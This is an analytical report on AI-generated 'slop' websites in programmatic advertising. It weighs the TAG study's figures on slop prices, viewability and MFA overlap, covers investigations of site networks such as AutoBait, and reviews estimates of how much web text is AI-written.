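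TAG's press release and summary do not make clear whether the price covers all slop or only the 12%. All slop seems somewhat more likely, given where TAG places the price. If it covers only the 12%, the CPM estimate of $5.46 does not hold, because it combines that price with viewability and invalid-traffic rates for all slop. The MFA condition makes little difference for clean inventory, since MFA sites took only a few percent of web spending.

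### What "clean" means

Clean inventory had 0.32% invalid traffic, and about a quarter of its measured impressions were not viewable. Business Insider's *Now that's what I call an insight* (2026) therefore cannot be literally right when it describes clean supply as media that is measurable, fraud-free and viewable.

"Clean" more likely describes the site or page, and means either everything the classifiers did not label as slop or everything that was neither slop nor MFA. Either group is broad enough to include national newspapers, neglected blogs and small forums, so the comparison doesn't show that slop outscored good publishers, although some coverage reads it this way. EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* raises the possibility that slop scores better than "inventory from quality publishers", and Ostwal writes that advertisers in some cases pay more for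 slop than for legitimate publishers. TAG reports that known publishers had effectively no slop, but its press release doesn't give their scores or prices separately. Those figures would be more useful to compare with slop than the average for all clean inventory.

### Deliberate design, automated buying or a small difference

Zaneis told Business Insider that slop resembles legitimate inventory the way a fake Hermès bag looks real at first glance. *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* (2026), from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), similarly describes slop as often "engineered to pass through verification filters". AAM sets standards for publishers, and the same article recommends the certificate AAM offers them for responsible use of AI.

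The comparison with a counterfeit bag is slightly off, because the bag's label is false, while most of the ads on slop pages really were on screen and, as far as the detectors could tell, the visitors were real people. A slot that stays in view and keeps loading new ads also earns more money, so a page designed purely for revenue would tend to score well even if its owner never thought about verification. An owner trying to beat the viewability test could probably do better than 77.2%. TAG's press release includes no evidence about what the owners intended.

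EMARKETER is more concerned that buyers' optimization software may be choosing the wrong inventory. Whether it does depends on the target the advertiser sets. With a minimum viewability of 75%, an average slop page qualifies and an average clean page just misses, while with a minimum of 70% both qualify. Software set to minimize the cost per true impression (TrueCPM) would avoid slop, which costs 15% more by that measure. Fiducia recommends TrueCPM as the main target, so advertisers who follow its advice should buy less slop, though because of its cost rather than its text.

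Automated buying could therefore lead some advertisers to slop and others away from it. This could explain the wide range in advertisers' exposure, but so could differences in how carefully companies choose sites. A better test would be to change the target for a random half of a campaign and see whether more of that half's spending goes to slop.

The viewability difference of 2.3 percentage points may also be too small to need either explanation. Across the Benchmark, the share of spending lost to non-viewable impressions fell from 22.7% to 13.3% in one quarter, and in early 2026 the better and weaker halves of advertisers differed by 6.7 points. The gap in invalid traffic is 27 impressions in 10,000. TAG's press release gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons. The study probably covered tens of millions of slop impressions, enough to make random variation between impressions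 negligible, but a few big sites with unusual layouts could still produce a gap this size.

AI slop scored about as well as everything else on viewability and invalid traffic, so those measures are nearly useless for identifying it. Any difference in these scores is probably small. The price gap is larger and harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear for the reasons above.

### What sales data would add

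Log-level data doesn't show whether anyone bought the product. If a true impression costs 15% more on slop pages than on other pages, it would have to produce 15% more sales to be equally good value.

Clicks are a poor substitute for sales. White told Digiday that it is hard to justify a campaign to a finance chief when it has a high click rate but no net incremental sales (sales that would not have happened without the ads). People can also click by accident on a crowded page. Pages that refresh their ads show more of them to each visitor, including those who were going to buy anyway. This can mislead an advertiser who credits every purchase to the ads the buyer saw beforehand.

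A proper test would randomly show visitors to slop pages either the ad or an unrelated one, such as a charity appeal, then compare how many in each group buy the product. Repeating the test on clean pages would show where the ads work better. But detecting a small effect takes many people. If 1% of visitors would buy the product anyway and the ad raises this to 1.02%, an advertiser needs about 3.9 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. At DeepSee's estimate, the 66 advertisers spent an average of about $12,000 each on slop in the quarter, enough for about 1.7 million true impressions at $7.08 per thousand. To reach enough people, they would have to pool their results or deliberately buy more ads on slop pages.

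Business Insider reports that Zaneis advises using "mixed models" instead of single metrics such as viewability. He may mean media mix models, which estimate the effect of each type of advertising from changes in spending and sales over time. These models are unlikely to detect slop at around 2% of web spending unless the advertiser enters it as a separate category. The 4A's cites research that found a higher cost per sale on MFA sites, which gives some reason to expect poor results from most slop. That research doesn't cover the 12% of slop outside MFA sites, which an advertiser who blocks only MFA sites would still buy.

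## Where the AI slop was concentrated

One advertiser in the study spent 0.11% of its money on AI slop, while another spent 13.84%. Neither could have inferred its own share from the averages of 1.3% and 2.4%.

### The spread across advertisers

If DeepSee's matched data covered all 66 advertisers, it included an average of about $515,000 in spending from each. An advertiser with that much spending would have spent about $570 of it on slop at the lowest rate and $71,000 at the highest.

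Very different distributions fit these figures. If all 66 companies had equal budgets, with 55 at 0.11% and 11 at 13.84%, the average would be 2.4%, although no company would be near it. It would also be 2.4% if one company was at each extreme and the other 64 were at about 2.3%. In the first case, most companies can ignore slop and a sixth have a serious problem. In the second, nearly all have the same small problem. A median and quartiles would show which case is closer to the truth, but TAG gives only the two extremes in its press release.

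The 13.84% maximum may come from a small account. A company with $20,000 of web spending would reach that rate by spending $2,768 on slop, which could be one badly set up campaign. The range also depends only on the companies with the lowest and highest rates, so it tends to widen as a study adds companies. A later study with 150 advertisers could easily report a higher maximum even if slop had not grown.

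### Known publishers and unknown domains

TAG found effectively no slop on known publishers, but classified 3.7% of impressions on unknown domains, about 1 in 27, as slop. An advertiser who avoided every unknown domain would therefore give up about 26 other impressions for each slop impression avoided.

The zero for known publishers may be partly due to the method. DeepSee labels whole domains, so it would miss a few hundred unedited AI pages on an otherwise respectable newspaper site. Mobian evaluates individual pages and could have found them, but TAG doesn't specify which method produced the result.

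If every site was either a known publisher with no slop or an unknown domain with 3.7% slop, the overall averages imply that unknown domains supplied between 35% and 65% of impressions (1.3 ÷ 3.7 and 2.4 ÷ 3.7). This estimate is rough because the averages are shares of spending and some sites may have fallen between the two groups. It still suggests that unknown domains were a large part of what these advertisers bought.

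An advertiser can make a better first guess at its own share of slop from the same 3.7% than from the headline figure. A company with a tenth of its impressions on unknown domains would expect about 0.4% of all its impressions to be slop, and one with nine tenths there would expect 3.3%. Even a company that bought only unknown domains would reach just 3.7% at the average rate, or a little over 4% of spending if slop was 19% more expensive. The advertiser at 13.84% must therefore have bought from a much worse part of the long tail than the others did.

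The number of sites an advertiser uses seems to be a weaker guide. In the Benchmark report for the same quarter, ANA counts 32,998 domains and apps for the better half of advertisers and 67,049 for the weaker half, yet made-for-advertising (MFA) sites took 1.1% of the better half's spending and only 0.8% of the weaker half's. This is partly because ANA deducts MFA spending last, after fees and after impressions that were invalid, unmeasurable or out of view, and by then the weaker half had much less money left. As a share of what remained, MFA took 2.0% in the better half and 2.4% in the weaker half. The weaker half did slightly worse on this measure, as one would expect, but the difference is small given that it used about twice as many sites.

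### Exchanges

TAG reports that large, established exchanges had "single-digit rates" of slop, while smaller and native-format exchanges reached 4% to 8%. (Native ads, such as the "recommended" links under articles, imitate the look of the page around them.) Rates of 4% to 8% are also single-digit, so the comparison as worded doesn't show that the large exchanges had less slop.

If all the smaller and native-format exchanges had at least 4% slop, the large ones must together have had less than 2.4%, because otherwise the overall average would have been above 2.4%. For example, if the smaller exchanges handled 20% of spending at a rate of 6%, they would contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall average. The other 80% of spending would then need a rate of 1.5% for the overall average to be 2.4%, or about 0.1% for it to be 1.3%.

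This reasoning assumes that the exchange rates are shares of spending, and it fails if "reached" refers only to the worst of the smaller exchanges. Even if it holds, it applies to the large exchanges as a group, and one of them could still have a high rate. Buyers would need the rate and amount of spending for each exchange to know which ones to avoid.

Small exchanges could also have a higher rate because they carry more unknown domains and fewer newspapers. An analyst could test this by comparing slop rates on unknown domains alone. If large and small exchanges had the same rate there, moving to a large exchange would help only because it offers more known publishers, and an advertiser could get the same benefit by choosing sites directly.

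### What the slop domains published

The 11,552 slop domains mostly covered parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles, personal finance and how-to advice. These are the usual subjects of content farms, and they suit automated writing. An article on how to braid hair, for example, needs no reporting and will still be usable in five years. Thousands of ordinary blogs cover the same subjects, so a site's subject is of little help in identifying it as slop.

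TAG also describes fabricated viral stories, "revenge fables" in which a wronged person gets even, and posts that use AI-generated pictures to provoke a reaction. Site owners mass-produced this material using near-identical templates and networks of cloned sites.

Because sites are cloned, there are far fewer owners than domains. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one such network, AutoBait, which the next section covers. Fewer than 60 networks of 200 sites each would account for all 11,552 domains. TAG does not estimate the number of owners.

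### A shared template as a warning sign

According to TAG, 30.0% of slop was on templated sites, compared with 1.2% of clean inventory. "Templated" must have a narrower meaning than usual here, since a large part of the web runs on ready-made designs. Even with a ratio of 25 to 1, being templated doesn't prove that a site is slop, because clean sites are so much more common that even a small percentage of them is a large number.

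Take 10,000 sites, of which 2.4% are slop. That is 240 slop sites, and 30% of them, or 72, are templated. Of the 9,760 clean sites, 1.2%, or 117, are templated. An advertiser who finds a templated site is looking at one of 189, and 72 of those are slop, which is 38%. In general, if the share of slop is s, the chance that a templated site is slop is

0.30 × s ÷ (0.30 × s + 0.012 × (1 − s)).

The result depends heavily on how much slop there was to begin with:

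| Starting point | Share of slop | Chance that a templated site is slop |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser with the least slop | 0.11% | 3% |
| Mobian's average | 1.3% | 25% |
| DeepSee's average | 2.4% | 38% |
| Unknown domains | 3.7% | 49% |
| Advertiser with the most slop | 13.84% | 80% |

Almost none of the templated sites a careful advertiser buys on are slop, but most of those the most exposed advertiser buys on are. At the average rates, a template is a good reason to review a site but not to block it without review. The absence of a template is only weak evidence that a site isn't slop, because 70% of slop was on sites without one. At DeepSee's average, it lowers the chance that a site is slop from 2.4% to 1.7%.

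TAG recommends treating high viewability and low invalid traffic on templated sites as a red flag, but those two measures add almost no evidence of slop beyond the template itself. An impression on a slop page was 1.03 times as likely to be viewable as one on a clean page, which would raise the 38% to about 39%.

All these percentages depend on the templated rates and the shares of slop using the same unit. The 1.3% and 2.4% are shares of money, but a "templated-site rate" may well be a share of domains. Slop could make up a far larger share of domains than of money, because each slop domain received so little. If ANA's figures of 32,998 and 67,049 are totals for the two halves, the advertisers used at most about 100,000 domains and apps, and 11,552 slop domains would be at least 11.5% of them. A templated site would then have about a three-in-four chance of being slop. If ANA's figures are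 averages per advertiser, the total could be much larger and that chance much lower.

The share of clean sites that are templated may also differ by type of site. If it were 2.4% among unknown domains instead of 1.2%, the 49% in the table would drop to 32%. If either vendor used shared templates as a criterion for labelling slop, a shared template would seem a better sign of slop in this study than in a test on sites that people had judged without considering the template.

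### How much slop was on MFA sites

In the study, 88% of slop inventory also counted as MFA, and Ostwal quotes the ANA's Weitzner as saying the overlap was close to 90%. Digiday explains the overlap by describing MFA as the business model and slop as the content.

At the 88% rate, slop on MFA sites alone accounted for 1.1% of web spending by Mobian's estimate and 2.1% by DeepSee's. The Benchmark's 1.1% for all MFA sites isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of all spending, not just web spending, and is calculated after fees and other losses. Of every $1,000 in Benchmark spending, $423 went to websites. At DeepSee's rate, about $8.90 of that went to slop on MFA sites. The Benchmark first deducts fees, which averaged 25.9% and would leave $6.60. If viewability on these pages was 77.2%, as for slop in general, about $5.10 would remain at the MFA step. The Benchmark's 1.1% is $11,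 so slop would be a little under half of it. Mobian's lower rate gives about $2.80, or a quarter. Impressions that could not be measured would reduce both amounts further.

The figures are therefore compatible. It appears that most slop was on MFA sites, but that more than half of the money spent on those sites went to other content. White told Digiday that slop is "the next iteration of MFA", but in early 2026 older kinds of MFA, such as recycled articles and slideshows, apparently still received most of that money. A list of MFA sites would therefore catch most slop as well as the other MFA content that a list of slop sites would mostly miss.

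The fractions are approximate. ANA's report apparently mixes different kinds of average. It puts fees at 25.9% for all advertisers but at 27.1% and 29.5% for the two halves, and an average calculated the same way throughout could not be lower for the whole group than for both halves. The slop shares, however, seem to be simple shares of total spending.

The two figures may also differ because they use different lists of MFA sites. Ostwal writes that the 88% qualifies as MFA "under existing definitions", which may not match the list the Benchmark used for its 1.1%. New sites are a particular problem because one that opened in February might not be labeled MFA until April. It would then be missing from the Benchmark's figure for January to March but could still count as MFA in an analysis published in July. If the 88% is a share of domains, as PPC Land's summary suggests, about 10,200 of the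 11,552 domains were MFA, and the share of slop spending on them could be higher or lower than 88%.

### The slop outside MFA

The 12% of AI slop outside made-for-advertising (MFA) sites matters little to an advertiser who blocks nothing. If that figure is a share of spending, blocking every MFA site would reduce slop from $13–$24 of every $1,000 spent to $1.60–$2.90.

Suppose an advertiser would have $24 of slop per $1,000 without blocking, but already uses a block list that stops 95% of the slop on MFA sites. About $1.10 of that slop still gets through, along with the $2.90 on other sites, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining slop is outside MFA sites. A better MFA list would therefore do little for this advertiser.

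Many of the study's advertisers probably already blocked MFA sites, since they had joined a programme that shows them their MFA spending. The data excludes any slop their lists had blocked. The overlap may be higher than 88% in the market as a whole, where fewer companies block MFA sites.

Zaneis told Adweek, in a passage that TAG reproduces in its July newsletter, that slop owners learned from how verification companies caught MFA sites and now build sites that stay under the thresholds for being flagged. This may be true of the 12% of slop inventory that was not labeled MFA, but it is harder to believe of slop in general, because the other 88% was labeled MFA.

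Some slop sites may avoid the MFA label without their owners intending it. PPC Land describes the 12% as slop without the crowded pages and bought traffic that MFA classifiers use to identify sites. Such a site is viable because its articles are cheap to produce. In the earlier example, an ordinary article earned 1 cent per visitor but lost money because each visitor cost 3 cents. If visitors arrive free from a search engine, the cent is income, and the owner doesn't need slideshows or refreshing ads. Axios reports that DoubleVerify put AutoBait's cost at under $2.25 per article page, which 225 free visitors would cover. This approach becomes more attractive to owners as more advertisers block MFA sites.

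### Social video

TAG calls social media the primary and fastest-growing environment for slop, but the study's slop percentages come only from ads on the open web.

TAG's only number for social media comes from one unnamed vendor, which considers 25% to 40% of the ad space in social video "misaligned" and attributes a large and growing part of that to slop. TAG's press release doesn't identify the platforms, the period or the number of videos behind the estimate. It also doesn't define "misaligned", which in advertising could mean anything from offensive videos to harmless ones that don't suit a brand. The 25% to 40% range covers all misaligned ad space, not only slop. If slop was half of that space, it would be 12.5% to 20% of the ad space in social video, and if it was a fifth, 5% to 8%.

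PPC Land presents the estimate alongside a December 2025 description of one-third of the YouTube Shorts feed as AI slop. That share is similar to the vendor's range, but it refers to the videos viewers are shown, and a platform may not place ads on all of them.

These platforms probably carry a lot of slop. Ostwal points out that AI video tools have made posts very cheap to produce and that the platforms reward people who post often. One example from the study is a video about a woman who leaves her house to a neighbour, whose mouth falls open when he sees what is inside. The maker of such a video doesn't need a website, a template or an account with an exchange, and the platform supplies the audience. However, this evidence doesn't provide a percentage, and the 1.3% to 2.4% measured on websites can't be applied to these platforms.

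## Investigations of individual AI site networks

In March 2026 the verification company DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 made-for-advertising (MFA) sites whose operators had left their AI prompts in the pages' code. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) named the network AutoBait. It is much smaller than the set of 11,552 domains that the TAG study classified as slop, but the prompts show how the operators made their articles and roughly what they paid, which spending records cannot show.

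### What the AutoBait code contained

Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but the articles and pictures were the same across the network. According to Axios, a single group ran all the sites, and many of the domains had hosted legitimate content until their owners let the registrations lapse. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died. Unlike a new domain, a lapsed one still has a history and some visitors.

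The operators used a template with blanks for the title, summary length and number of slides to ask a language model for a list-style article in which every slide revealed one "sign" or "warning". Each slide needed a literal headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words with a question to the reader, a hint of danger and exact colours or objects. The five to ten most shocking slides had to come first. The sample headlines were about skin symptoms, such as an oddly shaped mole.

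A second prompt turned each slide into a description for Flux 1.1 Pro, a commercial image model. The operators wanted pictures that looked like accidental phone snapshots, a little tilted, with tight close-ups of any symptom. Other templates produced trivia and personality quizzes of 100 questions each.

PPC Land (2026) points out that the article prompt doesn't require accuracy or sources. The trivia prompt does require accurate questions, but the operators can't have checked it closely, because it specifies 100 questions and then exactly three correct answers in total. The personality template specifies two possible results and later three. These mistakes fit the "little or no human input" part of the study's definition of slop.

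The prompts are the strongest evidence in DoubleVerify's account, since the company published them in full. Its statement that the network generated tens of millions of impressions is harder to check because the post doesn't list the domains. DoubleVerify also uses the post to advertise a product that blocks such sites. PPC Land reports that investors sued the company in May 2025 over its statements about how well it detected bots.

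### When an article pays for itself

The researchers put the cost of an article at less than $2.25, evidently by multiplying the 4 cents that the operators paid per slide by the 56 slides in the longest articles, which gives $2.24. The 4 cents seems to cover only the picture. The 2,800 to 3,900 words of text in a 56-slide article would probably add a few cents. The pictures for a 20-slide article would cost only 80 cents. These figures exclude domains, hosting and staff.

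If the operators sell their ad space at $3.58 per thousand impressions, the Benchmark's CPM in open marketplaces, and receive about 70% of that after intermediaries' fees, they earn $2.51 per thousand. An article would then recover its $2.25 cost after about 900 impressions. Each slide can have eight banners, so a 56-slide article can have 448 ad slots before any of them refresh, and two visitors who clicked through to the end would be enough to cover the cost.

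Few visitors do that, and the $3.58 CPM may be too high, because the Benchmark's figure includes expensive connected television ads and eight banners on one slide may each sell for very little. The table therefore also shows a CPM of $1, at which an article needs about 3,200 impressions.

| Slides seen per visit | Ads per visit, without refreshes | Visits needed at a $3.58 CPM | Visits needed at a $1 CPM |
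|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 112 | 402 |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 80 |
| 20 | 160 | 6 | 20 |
| 56 | 448 | 2 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that every slot sells. If only half do, it takes twice as many visits to repay an article. Ads that refresh reduce the number of visits needed, because they can add many impressions to each visit. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* describes an MFA page from 2024 that showed one visitor 67 ads for the brokerage Charles Schwab in less than ten minutes, along with ads for dozens of other brands. At 90 ads per visit, ten visits would repay an AutoBait article at the higher CPM.

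The table also leaves out the cost of buying visitors, which can be far larger than the cost of the article. At 3 cents a click, the price in the earlier example of an MFA site, 10,000 visitors cost $300. If each visitor sees 40 ads at the $3.58 CPM, the operator receives 10 cents per visitor and recovers the cost of the article after about 32 visits, compared with 22 if the clicks were free. At a $1 CPM, the operator receives 2.8 cents per visitor and loses money on every click, regardless of what the article cost.

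Cheap production matters most for pages with few visitors. If a human writer charged $100 for the same slideshow, the operator would make about $600 from 10,000 visitors at the higher CPM, compared with about $700 using AI. With 500 visitors, the operator would lose $65 using the writer but make $33 using AI. AI therefore makes it profitable to publish pages that few people visit, which is consistent with the average of about $71 that the study's advertisers spent per slop domain.

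If "tens of millions" of impressions means 20 to 90 million, the whole network earned its operators between $50,000 and $225,000 at the same prices, before they paid for any visitors. This is similar to DoubleVerify's estimate that one network in another scheme, which it calls DreamScheme, could make in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* explains that DreamScheme's operators use ads for AI companions to bring people to pages of paid search results and AI-written text.

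Earnings of this size limit how much AutoBait can have spent on production. Nagornov and colleagues write that a small team can run hundreds of sites that each publish dozens of articles a day. If 200 sites each published 24 different articles of the maximum length, the pictures would cost nearly $11,000 a day, and even $225,000 would run out within three weeks. The identical articles suggest that the operators more likely generated each article once and put it on many sites. If one article ran on all 200 sites, its $2.24 worth of pictures would cost about a cent per page.

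### Which brands and ad companies appeared on the sites

AutoBait's operators are anonymous, and DoubleVerify did not name the advertisers that paid them. More is known about the advertisers in an earlier case, Synthetic Echo, which DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) describes as a network of more than 200 sites. Many had names like NBC Sportz, CBS Newz and BBC Sportss, which resembled those of famous broadcasters. NBC Sportz copied and rewrote material from the sports site Bleacher Report and ran ads from large retailers next to it. Dozens of the sites had "sport" in their addresses, because many advertisers avoid hard news but consider sport safe.

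The operators also copied real publishers' ads.txt files, according to Digiday's *‘We’re seeing an immense uplift in the scale’*. An ads.txt file is a public list of the companies authorised to sell a site's ad space. Buyers' software checks the list to catch impostors, so a copied file can make a new site look as though established sellers represent it.

According to AdExchanger's *AI Slop Spoofs Popular Sports Sites*, Wired reporters found that the ad companies Criteo and Sharethrough served banners on many of the sites. The brands advertised included Asana, Oracle and Sephora.

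Adalytics traced the supply chain further for the 67 Schwab ads, which ran on a site it classified as MFA, not specifically as AI-written. An IPG agency bought the ads through Google's buying platform, and they passed through the exchanges OpenX, Magnite and Index Exchange. DoubleVerify monitored the ads, but monitoring doesn't block them, and the advertiser may not have paid for or switched on blocking. The case shows that a large brand's ads can appear on such a site even when the brand uses a professional agency, established exchanges and a verification company.

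A screenshot proves that the ad supply chain let at least one ad through, but it doesn't show how much the brand spends there. In the TAG study, even the advertiser with the least slop had 0.11% of its spending go to it. If the share of impressions was the same, a company that buys 100 million impressions a month would have 110,000 on slop pages, and an investigator who looked long enough could screenshot its ads too. Big brands are also more likely to appear in screenshots because they buy more ads.

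Investigators sometimes disagree about whether brands advertise on these sites. Gilit Saporta, who leads DoubleVerify's Fraud Lab, told Digiday that DreamScheme affected "nearly everyone". Rocky Moss, the co-founder of DeepSee, had been tracking such pages but had not yet seen brand ads on them. He thought the money probably came only from companies buying through Google. DoubleVerify declined to name the platforms and networks involved, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

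### NewsGuard's ads and site counts

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, ran a more systematic check in May and June 2023. Brewster, Fishman and Xu (2023), in *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms*, report that its analysts found 393 ads from 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites. The analysts browsed from the United States, Germany, France and Italy and took screenshots. They counted only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and did not publish their names.

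Google served 356 of the 393 ads, or 91%, although its rules prohibit ads on "spammy automatically-generated content". Google did not respond to NewsGuard's questions before publication. The 91% comes from the ads that a few analysts happened to see, and ad systems choose ads partly from data about the visitor, so it doesn't measure Google's share of all such advertising.

NewsGuard had identified 217 AI-written sites by then. Its analysts picked 55 that already displayed programmatic ads, so 55 out of 217 is not the proportion that carried ads from major brands. All 393 ads appeared beside articles containing chatbot error messages, such as an apology that "as an AI language model" it could not open a link. These were the most careless sites, and NewsGuard acknowledged that it could usually find a new AI-written site only if the operator had left such a message in.

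The check is more than three years old, but similar cases still occur. In October 2025 a site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the event. NewsGuard (2026) found ads for Expedia, AT&T, Skechers and other well-known brands on the story.

NewsGuard's count of AI-written news and information sites grew from 217 in June 2023 to 725 in February 2024, 1,150 in January 2025 and 3,006 in March 2026. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gave the latest figure, 3,749, in July. NewsGuard said in March that the count was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but the increase from March to July averaged only about 186 a month. Either growth slowed or the July figure was already out of date when the article appeared.

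Part of the long-term increase comes from a better search method. NewsGuard now uses software from the AI-detection company Pangram Labs to find candidate sites, and its analysts then remove false positives. The criteria may also have changed. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists four conditions a site must meet, including strong evidence that it publishes without significant human oversight. NewsGuard's announcement of the new system, published the same month, lists three and omits that one.

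NewsGuard's count also includes sites that do not exist to earn ad money. The company linked 358 of the 3,006 sites (12%) to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. The count covers only news and information sites, so it may leave out low-quality recipe or hairstyle sites that carry no news. Like DoubleVerify, NewsGuard sells advertisers a way to avoid the sites it counts.

DoubleVerify's figures rose faster. Flynn and Fischer report that the company found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth, as one would expect when adding a site costs almost nothing.

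### Sites that get their visitors from Google

Journalists have investigated slop businesses that do not need to buy visitors. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, September 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys established publications and fills them with AI articles. The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month. The company's publications include *Space Daily*, *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut*.

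*How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"* (Gillis, 2026) reports that the company had earlier hired gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and other countries to write cheap articles. The company admitted some use of AI as a writing aid, but the reporters concluded that much of the content was entirely AI-generated. *VegOut*'s founder, who had sold the site the previous summer, complained publicly about what the new owners had done with it.

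Brown Brothers Media said in 2025 that its sites had more than 50 million page views a month. With five ads on each page, that traffic would earn the company about $630,000 a month at the $3.58 CPM, or $175,000 at a $1 CPM. These sums are illustrative, not reported revenue, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the page views.

In *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report that, as far as they could tell, most visitors to Brown Brothers Media's sites came from Google. They found the company's articles at the top of Google News' personalised feed, often as several versions of one story. When the reporters first contacted Google, it gave a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. Less than two weeks after their first article appeared, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing.

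Purchases like these can mislead anyone who judges a site by its name. TAG found effectively no slop on known publishers, but a known publisher can be sold after a vendor has classified it. AutoBait's lapsed domains create the same problem on a smaller scale.

Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, has studied the French market since early 2024. He told Jordaan that he had identified 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French, and that fewer than 300 operators had launched more than 75% of them. That is an average of more than 37 sites each. Many of the sites exist to raise another site's search ranking by linking to it, so they may earn little or nothing directly from ads.

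Others depend on Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's app and on Android phones. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) explains that the sites' owners earn money from Google AdSense ads when readers click through to the site. According to Manach, two operators made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. At $2.51 per thousand impressions, this would take about 800 million impressions, or 80 million page views with ten ads each. That is a very large audience for one site, so the operators probably had a higher rate, more ads per page, or both.

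Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. But Manach classified as AI-generated almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025. These statements could both be true, because if operators produce enough articles, the small share that gets through can still fill much of the feed.

GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) presents figures from Next and the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie for 232 of these AI-generated news sites. In April 2026 they had 23 million visitors in France, nearly 40% of the population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google and 17% from Meta. Visitors spent less time on each page than on traditional media and viewed only a third as many pages.

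Next chose the 232 sites from those that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended prominently, so they are not typical of the 15,000. A monthly visitor may have opened only one article. Neither Manach nor Médiamétrie depends on selling ad verification, which makes the French figures a useful check on the vendors' claims. However, GESTE has an interest in the issue because it represents online publishers, who compete with these sites for readers and advertising.

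### How investigators connect sites to one another

Most investigators start with a few suspicious sites and look for technical traces that lead to others. Manach avoids automatic AI detectors because they make too many mistakes. He checks who registered a domain, which other sites use the same advertising account, whether the authors exist and how many articles they publish in a day.

DecryptAds, a company that researches advertising supply chains, used a similar approach in October 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI Scammers Use Fake Emily Blunt to Promote Recipes*, reports that the company's researcher Zach Edwards began with about 400 suspicious recipe sites and used technical fingerprints and advertising data to identify more than 2,100 MFA domains. One of the recipe sites, AddCakes, presents its author as a baker named Elena, whose pictures appear to be AI-generated likenesses of the actress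 Emily Blunt.

DecryptAds counted a recipe site as confirmed only if it had AI-generated author photos and signs of AI-written text, and someone had reviewed at least three of its pages. Patel warns that the 2,100 domains are not all confirmed AI sites. Sites that share an advertising account may have the same owner, or they may be independent blogs that use the same firm to manage their ads. The further an investigator follows such connections, the more likely the list is to include innocent sites.

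None of these networks is a random sample of slop, so their number and size can't be used to estimate its share of the web or of ad spending. Investigators also tend to catch careless operators, because careful ones are much harder to find. AutoBait's operators left their prompts in public code, the sites NewsGuard found early on still had chatbot error messages in their text, and many French operators used the same advertising account for several sites.

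## Counts of AI-written sites and tests of detection

Random samples of the web are less biased toward careless operators, and they contain far more AI text than one might expect from a slop share of 1.3% to 2.4%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That is far below the 90% of online content that Europol expected AI to generate by 2026, in a 2022 report cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

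### How much of the web contains AI text

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, covering January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of a large part of the web roughly once a month. Detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing, so the researchers measured both kinds of error and corrected for them. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text, and used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors missed.

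Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found a higher figure, 35% by mid-2025, because they looked only at newly published websites. They drew 33 monthly samples of web addresses from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each page. They extracted the longest paragraph from each copy, dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English, and ran the remaining paragraphs through Pangram, a commercial detector. They therefore judged each "website" by a single paragraph. The 35% includes text that a person wrote with AI assistance.

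Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI-generated share of new articles at 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 English articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl, ran each through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. It generally counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of the text to AI. This analysis replaced Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, which covered 43,000 articles up to May 2025 and used only one detector. The older estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

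Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* shows the difference between new pages and all pages most clearly, because it gives both figures for the same month. Of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% had significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so the dated pages may not be typical.

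Pew's 10% is hard to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages a month later. Both used Common Crawl and an open version of Pangram's detector. Visokay's team counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes about 42% of the archive. Even if none of the excluded pages had AI text, including them would only reduce 32.8% to about 19%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the correction for missed AI text and from Pew's use of all the text on a page, including menus and notices that can dilute an AI-written article.

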